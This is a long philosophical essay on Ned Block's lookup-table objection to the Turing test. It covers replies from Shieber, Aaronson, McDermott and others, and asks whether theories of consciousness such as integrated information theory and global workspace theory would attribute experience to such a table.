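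It is harder to say what sensible talk is evidence of. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the Turing test would be good inductive evidence of thought. Douglas Stalker objected two years later that a better explanation of a pass might be that the machine is just following a computational procedure. Shieber adds that it is hard to compare the explanations "it thinks" and "it looks up its replies in a table" without assuming an answer to the question in dispute. Physical limits offer a way round this problem, because nobody needs to compare the two explanations if no such table could exist.

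But we can infer very little about a machine's storage from one successful conversation. A machine could produce that conversation from a recording, which would take up hardly any space. A table has to be enormous only if it covers all the conversations that *might* have taken place. Shieber therefore needs a way to argue from the remarks judges make to the remarks they could have made, and he borrows one from computer science.

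In an interactive proof, a verifier sends randomly chosen challenges to a prover and accepts a small, calculable risk of error. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks have different patterns of connections. The verifier secretly chooses one of them, scrambles its labels and asks which network it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the patterns differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the scrambled network could then have come from either. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so twenty correct answers make the prover's claim very credible.

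Shieber treats the Turing test similarly. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for sensible talk if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge tries *k* sequences at random, and the machine responds sensibly to three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 after a hundred trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ after a thousand. The exact thresholds matter little, because changing them only changes how quickly the probability shrinks as *k* grows.

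The calculation assumes that the judge chooses questions at random, but real judges don't choose uniformly from every possible remark. If the programmers know what the judge will ask, or the judge keeps to subjects that the machine handles well, a small table may be enough. Shieber says that a transcript of a successful test therefore proves nothing to a later reader, who can't tell how the judge chose the questions. He offers interactive proofs as an analogy for how a limited number of conversations can support a conclusion about a general capacity, and doesn't claim to have a formal proof about the Turing test.

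### Half a minute of conversation

The size of the largest possible table determines how long a conversation it could cover. Shieber measures conversation in bits, using Claude Shannon's estimate that English conveys about one bit per character once we allow for how predictable it is. If the judge's remarks convey *n* bits, the judge might have said about 2ⁿ different things, and the table needs a row for each. The longest conversation it can handle is therefore one for which 2ⁿ equals the available storage.

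In the 2007 paper, Shieber assumed an implausibly generous amount of storage, with one bit in every cubic Planck length of an accessible universe 15 billion light years across. That gives fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, the table would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal rate of 200 words a minute. Even with a thousand orders of magnitude more storage, the table would run out after about 800 words.

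Seven years later, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also took account of the time that signals need to cross the machine. In a test that lasts half a minute, a row stored a light year away is useless, because a signal from it would arrive a year late. A shorter test therefore means a smaller usable machine, which in turn means an even shorter test. The calculation settles at about 27 seconds. His supplement to the paper includes these cases:

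| Storage | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per cubic Planck length | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only rows near enough for a signal to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The same density, in a machine the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| The holographic limit, allowing for signals | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

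The results are close together because extra storage lengthens the conversation so little. At 200 words a minute, the judge produces about 17 bits a second, so the table has to double in size for every 0.06 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old, with a thousand times the volume, would add just over half a second.

In a blog post about the paper, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", and that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. His figures support a slightly weaker claim. Only the sphere one mile in radius gives a limit of a few seconds, and that result depends on an assumption about storage technology. The limits based on physics alone are between about 18 and 27 seconds.

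These times also assume continuous speech. In the original test the judge types, which is slower than talking. The tree doesn't branch on the machine's replies either, so a conversation in which the judge speaks half the time could last roughly twice as long. Twenty-seven seconds of speech is about ninety words, so even a table that used all the storage within reach would run out once the judge had typed about that many. That might take a few minutes, but Block's machine has to last an hour.

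Shieber's two steps make a strong case that anything able to pass repeated, unrehearsed tests of even moderate length is not a lookup table. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, he also needs the premise that a general capacity for sensible talk without exponential storage is sufficient for intelligence. He does not argue for this premise, and he says that he has answered only Block's objection to the Turing test and that some other objection might succeed.

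### Tables and methods

Addition shows on a smaller scale why ruling out the table leaves this gap. A table that gave the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers would need a row for every possible list. Each list contains 200 digits, so there would be 10²⁰⁰ rows, more than the universe could store. But the method children learn at school, which consists of a hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, fits on a page. Adding one more number to the list multiplies the number of rows by ten billion, but adds only one line of working for a person using the method. Anyone who gives correct totals for lists chosen at random must therefore be using a method, but this doesn't show that they understand numbers, because a pocket calculator can give correct totals too.

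Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, makes this contrast precise. Growth is polynomial if it stays within a fixed power of the problem's length *n*, such as *n*², and exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ. The number of steps in schoolbook addition is proportional to the number of digits, while the addition table grows exponentially. Aaronson names Block, Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque and Shieber among those who had already applied the distinction to the Turing test. They were mostly concerned with Searle's Chinese room and whether a machine that passes really understands. Aaronson uses the table to draw a conclusion about whether a machine could pass at all.

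Aaronson is arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who claims on the basis of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer could simulate a human mathematician. Aaronson supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decided the other was conscious. A finite table could then pair every possible history of their conversation with a suitable next reply, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass must therefore argue that a successful program would need too much time or memory, not that passing is uncomputable.

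Penrose recognised the problem and answered that a computer might produce the right outputs by chance, but that this would leave open the question of how anyone decides which mathematical statements are true. Aaronson objects that this reply gives up the search for a task that people can perform and computers can't, and appeals instead to what happens inside the machine. In effect, Penrose has to rely on a form of psychologism, because he can't fault the table's outputs.

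Aaronson acknowledges a difficulty with his approach in a note. Complexity theorists study what happens as a problem grows without limit, but human conversations have a maximum length. For a test of fixed length, the table has a fixed size, which can't be called "exponential" because the word describes a rate of growth. Aaronson replies that it may not make sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrary lengths, because the test refers to human beings, who can only converse for a finite time. To the extent that it does make sense, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the test.

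The second reply clarifies which question Aaronson is asking, but it doesn't make growth rates decisive for a one-hour test. As he notes elsewhere in the essay, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet for practical purposes it is much faster than one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The table's actual size excludes it from a real test. The growth rate explains why that size becomes impossible so early, and why better technology would hardly help. This also partly weakens Block's question about postponing and avoiding the explosion, because for the purpose of evidence it is enough that no table can postpone it for long.

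The table's impossible size does not prove that a compact program could pass the Turing test with fewer resources. Aaronson considers the speculation that every program able to pass would need exponential resources, which would make the table essentially the best anyone can do. He sees no compelling evidence for this, and adds that even if it were true, mathematicians could not currently prove it, since they can't yet prove much better-defined conjectures about computational difficulty. If it were true, no computer in our universe could simulate a human conversation of any appreciable length, and the brain would have to work in some way that no efficient program could imitate.

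Some of Searle's critics have argued that if a compact program did pass, we could explain its success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, much as we would expect of a mind. On this view, the program has a mind *because* it is compact, even though a table with no mind would give exactly the same replies. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but does not endorse it. The size of the table is not enough to support the argument. Block's particle simulator might also be compact in this sense, although its program would contain only equations of motion and a starting state for each particle.

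## Is the table really without intelligence?

The objections about the table's size don't address Block's second premise, that the table has no intelligence. According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts its conclusion, but they are wrong to do so because nobody has shown that the table is mindless.

### What the table lacks

Block calls the machine's replies echoes of its programmers' intelligence. He explains in a note that he denies the machine intelligence because its replies are *mere* echoes, with only the most elementary processing behind them. Second-hand lines alone would not show that it is unintelligent, since a thinking person can speak them, as actors do. Because Block's objection is to the processing, he denies intelligence even to a table formed by cosmic accident.

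The answer then depends on the "richness" of processing that the table lacks and that Block admits he can't describe. Two of his other remarks suggest he might have described it in terms of how internal states affect one another. Early in the paper he mentions a plausible view on which a creature is intelligent if it has beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways in response to its senses and to one another. In a late note he says that some symbol-manipulating systems are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states.

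Intelligence can't require too exact a resemblance to human minds, or Block's Martians wouldn't count as intelligent. But an inference system that works directly on English sentences and one that translates them into logical notation both keep information in a form that later inferences can use, whereas Block's machine keeps only its place in the conversation.

Block also had reason to distrust the impression that a system is stupid. William Lycan had objected to his example of an artificial body run by a crowd of people. Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's sensory cortex, the molecules around you wouldn't look like an experience either. Block admitted that this changes our intuitions about the example, but thought he could revise the example to avoid the problem. He concluded that nobody should rely on an intuition without asking where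 it comes from. He traced his intuition about his own machine to the extreme simplicity of its processing.

### If we turned out to be tables

One objector asks what Block would say if people, including Block, turned out to process information just as his machine does. Block answers that he isn't sure. Perhaps "intelligence" refers to whatever processing goes on in human heads, and then he would have to admit that his machine is intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist must agree that God would then exist, but this gives him no reason to believe in God now.

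Block's position therefore commits him to the empirical claim that human beings are not lookup tables, which he readily defends. If you were one, someone would long ago have recorded the remark you just heard, along with your answer, and put both into your brain. Block calls this patent nonsense and adds that the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology, though crude, count overwhelmingly against it.

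Block takes a harder line in a note. He argues that some minimal description limits what each word can refer to. Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who told tall stories about himself, but he could not have been a brick, and tigers might turn out to be automata but not ideas. Block thinks a string-searching machine fails the minimal description of an intelligent thing. If he is right, and we turned out to be lookup tables, none of us would ever have had a thought.

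If we discovered that we were lookup tables ourselves, Block's rule would imply that we don't think. That is very hard to accept, since anyone who wondered what to make of the discovery would apparently be thinking. Most people would sooner conclude that some tables can think. We are not tables, so this doesn't show that Block's machine is intelligent. But we seem to be more certain that we think than of any rule about which processing counts as thinking, so Block needs to argue for his rule.

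### The role of earlier states

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use Block's machine against the view that anything with the right inputs and outputs has a mind. In a passage that McDermott quotes, they object that the state behind the machine's early replies "plays the wrong kind of role in causing" the state behind its later ones.

Suppose you tell a friend that you have sold your car. Later she offers you a lift, doesn't ask where you parked, and isn't surprised when you mention the bus. One belief contributes to all three reactions, each time in combination with other things she knows. If you tell Block's machine the same thing, it moves to a new place in the tree. The branches below that place contain the offer of a lift and the unsurprised reply about the bus, but the machine doesn't work out either one from the news about the car.

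Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also compare the machine to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that this commits a common fallacy he calls misplaced anthropomorphism, in which someone imagines a person doing the job of one part of a computer and assumes the whole computer understands just what that person would. A clerk with a long list could do the job of the lookup routine in Block's machine without following the conversation. But the routine is only one part of the machine, and McDermott thinks the proper comparison is between a person and the whole table. He believes Searle made the same mistake about the man in the Chinese room.

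Computers also have several layers, and it isn't obvious which of them to compare with a person. A Java program runs on a "virtual machine", which is software that looks up each step in a list of coded instructions. Beneath it, another machine looks up its own instructions in a table. An intelligent program, if there could be one, would depend on just as much looking up. McDermott adds that a program might remember that the judge had set it three arithmetic problems but would not remember looking up its replies, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

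McDermott is right that we can't infer what a machine understands from what a clerk inside it would understand. But the comparison with square roots works without a clerk. One device stores the square roots of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Another finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1.5, dividing 2 by the guess to get 1.333, averaging the two to get 1.417, and repeating with the new guess. In the second device, each result helps produce the next, and the same procedure would work for a number nobody had thought of. Neither device understands anything, but they differ in the way Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson had in mind.

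### What a tree leaves open

McDermott has two arguments of his own. The first is that a diagram of the tree version shows what a machine would say at each point but not how it gets from one point to the next. Any digital computer that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so one could draw a tree of all the conversations it might have, even if its program were intelligent.

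The machine also needs little storage to keep track of its place. To distinguish 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ places it needs log₂(10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰) bits, or about 58,000. McDermott rounds this down to 50,000, about six kilobytes. If the moves from place to place follow no pattern, the circuits that compute them will be astronomically large. But the diagram is also consistent with a program that uses the six kilobytes to store sentences such as "my husband's name is Herb", or the changing weights of an artificial neural network, and works out its next reply from those.

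So a machine isn't trivial merely because somebody can describe its behaviour with a tree. But Block also specified that his machine finds its replies by matching the conversation so far against a stored list. McDermott acknowledges that his first argument doesn't cover such a machine, so he needs the second.

### Unrolling a small agent

The second argument begins with a program that has beliefs and turns it into Block's machine by a series of small steps. McDermott has to assume that such a program is possible, so he supposes that cognitive scientists might one day produce a computational model of Aunt Bertha in which each of her psychological states corresponds to a state of the program. The program would believe or intend whatever she believed or intended in the corresponding state. He leaves felt experience out of the assumption.

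McDermott defends this assumption on the grounds that psychologists already take it for granted in much of their research, and that scientific psychology would hardly be possible if the brain could not be modelled even approximately. He says that anyone who rejects it has already decided that no program could be intelligent, and so does not need Block's machine. McDermott can fairly make the assumption when arguing with Block, because Block also thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

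The model of Aunt Bertha runs in a loop until a timer stops it after an hour. On each pass, it reads a remark, uses its store of knowledge to produce a reply, and updates the store. McDermott's theorem is that a series of transformations can turn this loop into a list of "if" statements that matches Block's table row by row, without changing any reply. To keep the proof simple, he supposes that the program runs on a single processor and that no outside event interrupts the conversation. Any random numbers the program uses are drawn while the table is being built and stay fixed afterwards.

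This procedure is unrolling, and a toy agent shows how it works. The judge has two turns, and on each of them may type only "My name is Ann" or "What's my name?" The agent has one memory slot, which is blank at the start, and it follows two rules:

- In response to "My name is Ann", it says "Hello, Ann" and writes "Ann" in the slot. If the slot already contains the name, it says "So you said."
- In response to "What's my name?", it reads out the name in the slot. If the slot is blank, it says "You haven't told me."

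A programmer can unroll the agent as follows:

1. *Write out the loop.* There are only two turns, so two copies of the rules, one after the other, can replace the instruction to repeat them.
2. *Anticipate the inputs.* The programmer splits the first copy into two branches, one for each remark the judge might make.
3. *Compute each reply.* The slot is blank at the start, so each branch has only one possible outcome. The first branch now just prints "Hello, Ann" and writes "Ann" in the slot, while the second prints "You haven't told me" and leaves the slot blank.
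4. *Do the same for the second turn.* Each branch splits in two again, which makes four. If the judge has given her name and now asks for it, the slot must contain "Ann", so the programmer replaces the instruction to read the slot with an instruction to print "Ann".
5. *Discard the memory.* No remaining instruction reads the slot, so writing in it has no effect and the programmer can delete it.
6. *Flatten the branches.* In place of choices nested inside other choices, the programmer writes a single list in which each condition gives everything the judge has typed so far.

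The result is a lookup table with six rows:

| Judge's remarks so far | Reply |
|---|---|
| My name is Ann. | Hello, Ann. |
| What's my name? | You haven't told me. |
| My name is Ann. / My name is Ann. | So you said. |
| My name is Ann. / What's my name? | Ann. |
| What's my name? / My name is Ann. | Hello, Ann. |
| What's my name? / What's my name? | You haven't told me. |

The same steps work for the model of Aunt Bertha, except that the first remark alone produces about 10³⁶⁷ branches. The model starts with the fact that her husband's name is Herb, and it may later add that the judge's name is Pradeep. As the branches run out of time, the unrolling discards these facts, because the table now contains every effect they could have had on a reply. McDermott describes the result as "behaviorist heaven", in which any fact about what the program believes amounts to a vast but finite list of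 dispositions to behave.

### Where the intelligence goes

McDermott then asks at which step the program stops being intelligent. Its abilities never change. If Aunt Bertha has a doctorate in mathematics, both the original program and the finished table can discuss mathematics as she would. He finds no plausible step at which the program could lose its mental states, so he concludes that if the original program has them, the table does too.

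He also rejects two possible arguments that the table is mindless. The table never returns to an earlier state, but hardly any complex program does. It would repeat a conversation exactly if somebody restarted it and typed the same remarks, but any other physical system would also repeat its behaviour if it could be returned precisely to its original condition.

The question about the steps is weaker than it seems, because small changes can add up to a large one. A device might add two single-digit numbers by counting, until an engineer replaces the counting with stored answers, one sum at a time. After all hundred possible sums have been replaced, the device never counts, but it still gives every answer correctly. We can be sure that it changed from a counting device into a table without being able to say which replacement changed it.

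McDermott supports his case by comparing the unrolling to the work of compilers, which translate and speed up other programs. If a loop carries out some operation *A* a certain number of times, a compiler may rewrite it to carry out *A* three times on each pass, so that the program checks less often whether to continue. Both versions carry out *A* equally often, so it would be odd to say that the second had lost anything important. The first step in unrolling the toy agent is like this. The third and fourth steps are different, because they replace operations with their results. Compilers do this on a small scale when they write 6 in place of 2 × 3, but a program with a million other multiplications still multiplies. The unrolling replaces every operation that the agent used to choose its replies.

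The fifth step removes the slot that held the agent's only remembered fact. But the table still keeps a record of the judge's remarks, which is used to find the right row. This record functions partly as a memory. If an engineer secretly changed the record in a larger table from "My name is Ann" to "My name is Amy", all the later replies that used the name would change together. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's complaint is therefore weaker for facts that the judge has supplied during the conversation.

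The argument is much stronger for what Aunt Bertha knew beforehand. Her belief about her husband's name was a single item in the model, and it affected an enormous number of possible replies. An engineer could make the model call him Harry by changing that item. To make the table do the same, the engineer would have to find and rewrite every affected row, because nothing in the table represents the husband's name separately from the replies.

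McDermott could answer that we can still say what the table believes. Each place in it corresponds to the state the model would have reached after the same remarks, so we can credit the table with the model's beliefs in that state. But different models can produce the same table. McDermott himself distinguishes a program that thinks it is Aunt Bertha, which he calls "delusional", from one that knows it is a program and lies. Suppose the two would give the same replies, with the same pauses, to anything typed in the hour. Unrolling would turn them into identical tables and discard the stored beliefs that distinguished them. The table can't have inherited both sets of beliefs, and nothing in it determines which set it inherited.

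McDermott considers the objection that only dispositions are left at the end, and that philosophers refuted behaviourism decades ago. He replies that behaviourists failed because they could never complete their definitions of mental states, which had too many alternatives and kept mentioning further mental states. For the table, the definitions would be enormous but complete, because only finitely many things can happen and Aunt Bertha has put aside her other desires for the hour. This may answer Chisholm and Geach, who complained about the definitions, but it doesn't answer Putnam, whose perfect actors behave just like people in a different mental state. The sincere program and the lying one also behave alike while differing in mental state.

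A table formed by cosmic accident causes McDermott a further difficulty, because it was never a model of anybody and has no earlier beliefs to inherit. He says that if tables could form by chance, nearly all of them would print gibberish, but a few would settle any mathematical conjecture or compose symphonies in the style of Mozart. He denies that most of these tables would have psychological states, but thinks we can't exclude the possibility for a table that can pass the Turing test, because it might be an optimised version of a mind. But the composing table and the conversing table work in the same way and differ only in what they print. If only one of them has beliefs, the difference must come from their outward behaviour, and Block argued that outward behaviour is not enough.

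Block could therefore accept McDermott's theorem, which proves that unrolling a program preserves its replies. Psychologism implies that a program may lose its intelligence while its replies stay the same, if the processing behind them changes enough, and unrolling removes nearly all of that processing. To show that unrolling also preserves the program's beliefs, McDermott needs the further premise that anything with the same replies has the same beliefs, which Block denies.

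McDermott's more cautious claim, that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, is easier to defend. The premise that it is mindless depends on a theory of what beliefs are. If beliefs are internal states that combine with one another to produce behaviour, as functionalists hold, the table has few or none. Someone who thinks that having a belief is being disposed to say and do the right things doesn't have this reason to deny that the table has beliefs.

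### Chaos inside

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He compares the machine's answers to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers the lines to another. A listener who noticed the whispering would stop crediting the speaker with the poetry, without needing to know anything about his brain.

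Ben-Yami's view fits several of Block's own examples. We stop crediting the chess player and the two-way radio with intelligence once we learn where their moves and words come from. A behaviourist who counts the source of a speaker's words as part of the speaker's linguistic behaviour can therefore distinguish Aunt Bertha from the machine, even if they would give identical replies. Ben-Yami's view also explains why discovering that we were lookup tables would not persuade us that we had never had a thought.

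But nobody whispers to a table formed by cosmic accident. Ben-Yami could say that this table is intelligent, but he would then give up the verdict he shares with Block. Or he could say that its printouts aren't speech, any more than words that waves leave in the sand by chance. The comparison with sand is weak, because the table would respond suitably to anything the judge typed. A better reason to deny that the printouts are speech might be that the table has never learnt a language or talked to anyone before.

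Donald Davidson's Swampman, which McDermott mentions in another connection, tests that reason. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of Davidson who forms by chance in a swamp, and he has never learnt anything either. Suppose that a second accident produces the robot version of Block's table, which for the next hour would do whatever Swampman would do in any situation. Neither has a past, and nobody supplies either of them with words. Anyone who believes that Swampman thinks and the robot doesn't must explain the difference by what goes on inside them, and so must accept psychologism. To avoid this, Ben-Yami would have to either deny that Swampman can think or accept that the robot thinks too.

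## What theories of consciousness say about a table

Block's 1981 argument is about thought, and McDermott's reply leaves experience aside, so even if Block's machine can't think, it might still feel something. It is doubtful that only thinking things have experiences. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that many simple organisms may have experiences even though their cognition isn't very good.

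In the same interview, Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience) from access consciousness (the availability of information for thinking, deciding and reporting). He thinks some machines may have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Theories of consciousness are attempts to identify what experience depends on, so each provides a premise that might settle whether the table feels anything.

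### Causal roles and broadcasting

Functionalists identify a pain by its causal role. Injury typically causes it, and it combines with beliefs and desires to cause wincing, complaints and a wish for it to stop. Block's machine could complain of a headache in the third minute and ask for a quieter subject in the tenth, but no separate headache state would help cause both remarks.

The Coke machine in Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* shows why a functionalist might hesitate over whether a table feels anything. The machine has two states, "needs ten" and "needs five". If a programmer unrolls it into a tree that covers three coins, there are seven places where a coin can arrive. At five of them the tree does what the machine would do in "needs ten". At the other two, one reached by a nickel and one by a dime and then a nickel, it does what the machine would do in "needs five". A functionalist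 could group these two places together and say that the tree is in "needs five" at either of them. But they are separate entries that share only what comes out next, whereas the machine returns to the same state each time. With enough grouping, one could find Aunt Bertha's headache in a large table, along with the feigned headache of an actress who would give the same replies. A functionalist who wants to deny that the table feels anything therefore has to insist that feeling requires distinct states that act on one another.

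Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed, is more specific about the organisation consciousness requires. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a central network broadcasts it to them. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) reduces the theory to two functions: sensory areas create contents, and the workspace makes them available for widespread use. Block's machine has a single routine that finds the next reply, so it has nothing to broadcast and no other processes to receive a broadcast.

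Some versions of the theory are harder to apply. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) quotes Daniel Dennett's warning against treating global accessibility as the cause of a further condition called consciousness. For Dennett, the accessibility *is* consciousness. If a judge tells Block's machine her name, every later reply can take account of it. Anyone who measures accessibility only by its effects on what a system says would therefore have to say that the table has it. The table lacks accessibility only if broadcasting has to be an event inside the system.

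Recurrent processing theory more clearly implies that a lookup table is not conscious. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who proposed the theory, holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that a person sees something consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A lookup table only follows a branch of a tree, which involves no such feedback.

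### Rows that nobody reads

The tree version answers fifty remarks by printing fifty of its stored replies. If somebody had deleted all the others beforehand, the machine would have carried out the same steps. The unused replies give it a general capacity for sensible talk, but it is less clear how they could affect what it feels.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this problem for a much wider class of machines in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He was arguing against the view that anything running the right program is conscious. He imagined a computer made of water troughs that runs a program supposed to produce an experience. He then described another device, Olympia, which goes through the corresponding steps for one input, using a mechanism so simple that it can't respond to any other. Olympia isn't running the program, because a different input would lead to the wrong result.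 So Maudlin attached copies of the original computer, ready to take over if the input differed. The whole device now responds correctly to every input and therefore runs the program, but for the actual input the copies never move. If rust jammed them, the device would no longer be running the program, even though nothing that happens during the computation would change.

Maudlin assumed that whether an experience is occurring depends on the physical activity at the time. On that assumption, jamming idle machinery can't end an experience, so running the program can't be what produces one.

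The unread rows of Block's tree are like Olympia's idle copies. If experience depends only on current activity, as Maudlin assumes, the full table feels no more than a recording of the same fifty replies would, and hardly anyone thinks a recording feels anything. (The string version is less clear, because its search compares the judge's words with strings that it then rejects.) A functionalist can reject Maudlin's assumption and argue that the copies' readiness to take over is a real feature of the device, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody strikes it. This reply shows that unread rows *could* matter, but it gives no reason to think that adding them to a recording would make it feel anything.

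### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from features that its proponents believe every experience has, and looks for their physical counterparts. One such feature is unity. Someone who sees a red ball experiences its colour and shape together, as parts of one experience. Proponents conclude that whatever underlies an experience must also be a whole, with causal powers beyond those of its parts, and they measure how far it meets this condition with a number called Φ (phi).

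Suppose that two electronic elements, A and B, each copy the other's last value. Cutting the influence in either direction changes what the pair would do next. Now suppose that B copies A, but A takes its value from outside. B has no influence on A, so cutting the connection in that direction loses nothing. Φ is roughly what is lost at the least damaging cut, so it is zero for this one-way pair and for any feedforward system, in which signals travel only from input to output.

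Calculating Φ requires knowing what the elements would do if set to other values, so a silent element can still contribute. Proponents of IIT therefore reject Maudlin's assumption that only current activity matters. They also count only the effects that physical parts have on one another. On this view, a program's variables describe what the circuits do but have no causal powers of their own. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) explains that a software simulation of a network with feedback would therefore not be enough for consciousness. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, conclude that typical computers are unsuitable for supporting consciousness, however closely their behaviour resembles ours.

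IIT applies to devices, so whether a lookup table is conscious according to the theory therefore depends on how it is physically built. Running a table on an ordinary computer would not make the computer conscious, but neither would running a detailed model of Aunt Bertha's mind. A table built as a feedforward circuit would have a Φ of zero. But Doerig and colleagues point out that engineers could add a component with a very high Φ and a second component that cancels its effect on the output. Aaronson showed, and Tononi agreed, that some simple grids of logic gates have a very high Φ. A lookup table containing such a grid could have a higher Φ than a human brain while giving the same replies as before. Its experience would also be unrelated to what it said. In one of Doerig and colleagues' examples, a system reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

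### Biological views

Other theorists think that experience depends on biology. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that complex computation alone can't give rise to consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* groups Block with Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who emphasise biology.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, different physical structures make different things fragile. Those who think the right computation is enough for consciousness regard the realizer as unimportant. Block thinks this is hasty, because experience may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the computation. According to Carroll's summary, Block is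 more open-minded than Seth about materials and would accept different chemical reactions if they did the same physiological work.

Block's 1981 objection to the table concerned only its information processing. He has recently gone further, suggesting that a machine might process information exactly as we do and still feel nothing. On this view, a table on a silicon chip has no experiences, but that has little to do with its being a table. If somebody stored the rows in living neurons, a biological theorist would have to say which mechanisms matter before judging whether the table has experiences.

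### The unfolding argument

The theories disagree about what experience requires, and Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support some of them. These are theories like IIT and recurrent processing theory, which they call "causal structure" theories because they identify consciousness with a pattern of interaction between parts.

Their argument begins with a result from computer science. A recurrent network, in which signals can loop back, and a feedforward network, in which they can't, can each approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. So for every recurrent network there is a feedforward network that behaves in the same way, although it may need many more neurons. Replacing one with the other is called unfolding. Four premises lead to the conclusion:

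1. Scientists studying consciousness rely on physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't treat internal measurements as signs of consciousness in advance, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what they want to discover.

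Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an unfolded implant. The patient would still say that she enjoyed the sound of the rain, and would give the same answers in every hearing test. If causal structure theorists agree that she still hears consciously, their theory is false. If they deny it, no test could support them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that their position is unscientific.

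Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory because a feedforward network can also broadcast. In their model, each layer of the workspace copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any stage. But this exemption depends on the choice of substitute. A lookup table could give the patient's answers without broadcasting anything. A workspace theorist who says the table feels nothing is then in the same position as a defender of IIT who says it of the implant.

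Unfolding also changes much less than the unrolling that McDermott describes. A programmer can unfold a network by copying it once for each moment of its operation, which keeps all its calculations and removes only the loops. A table replaces the calculations with their results. So a person can believe that the patient still hears the rain without believing that a table would.

### How defenders of integrated information theory reply

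Larissa Albantakis accepts the consequence that Doerig and colleagues find unacceptable. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), she says that simple examples show how two systems with the same input-output function can differ in integrated information, even if they pass through the same overall states in the same order. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) treats that result as an objection, and proposes that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern. This proposal wouldn't require a lookup table to get the same value as the machine it imitates. The Coke machine moves back and forth between two states, while its unrolled version never returns to a state it has left, so their patterns differ.

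Another response is to test IIT on people and then extend it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues say that evidence from the human brain could validate the theory, which would then support conclusions about other systems. This challenges the fourth premise. Researchers already do something similar on a small scale when they find that a certain eye movement goes with people's reports of what they see, and then use the eye movement instead of asking for a report. If Φ tracked human reports closely enough, scientists might reasonably trust it where reports were missing or suspect.

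Doerig and colleagues agree that Φ may be a good *marker* of consciousness in people. They explain this by noting that brains have to fit inside skulls and that feedback makes processing efficient. Identifying consciousness with Φ is a much stronger claim, and human evidence can't distinguish it from the claim that consciousness accompanies a kind of processing that brains happen to do with feedback. So the reply shows that there can be evidence for IIT, but that evidence may not favour IIT over its functionalist rivals.

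*When philosophical nuance matters* questions whether functionalists and supporters of IIT and recurrent processing theory are as far apart as they seem. Both groups allow that many materials could have the required structure, so their dispute may be about how much internal detail belongs in a description of what a system does. A lookup table and a person share only the least detailed description, which lists inputs and outputs.

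### A dilemma for every theory

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the argument to nearly all theories of consciousness. A theory predicts one or more possible experiences from data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan. An experimenter infers an experience from a report or other behaviour. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience isn't among those it predicted.

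Suppose that the internal data can change while the reports stay the same. Two systems could then both report "I see a cat", for example, while the theory predicts a visual experience of a cat from one system's internal workings and no experience from the other's. The experimenter makes the same inference about both, so at least one prediction must contradict the inference. Since this is possible for every report, Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or experimenters' inferences are all wrong. They mention neural networks and universal computers as systems that could be substituted, and set aside "astronomically-large look-up ledgers" as less reasonable examples.

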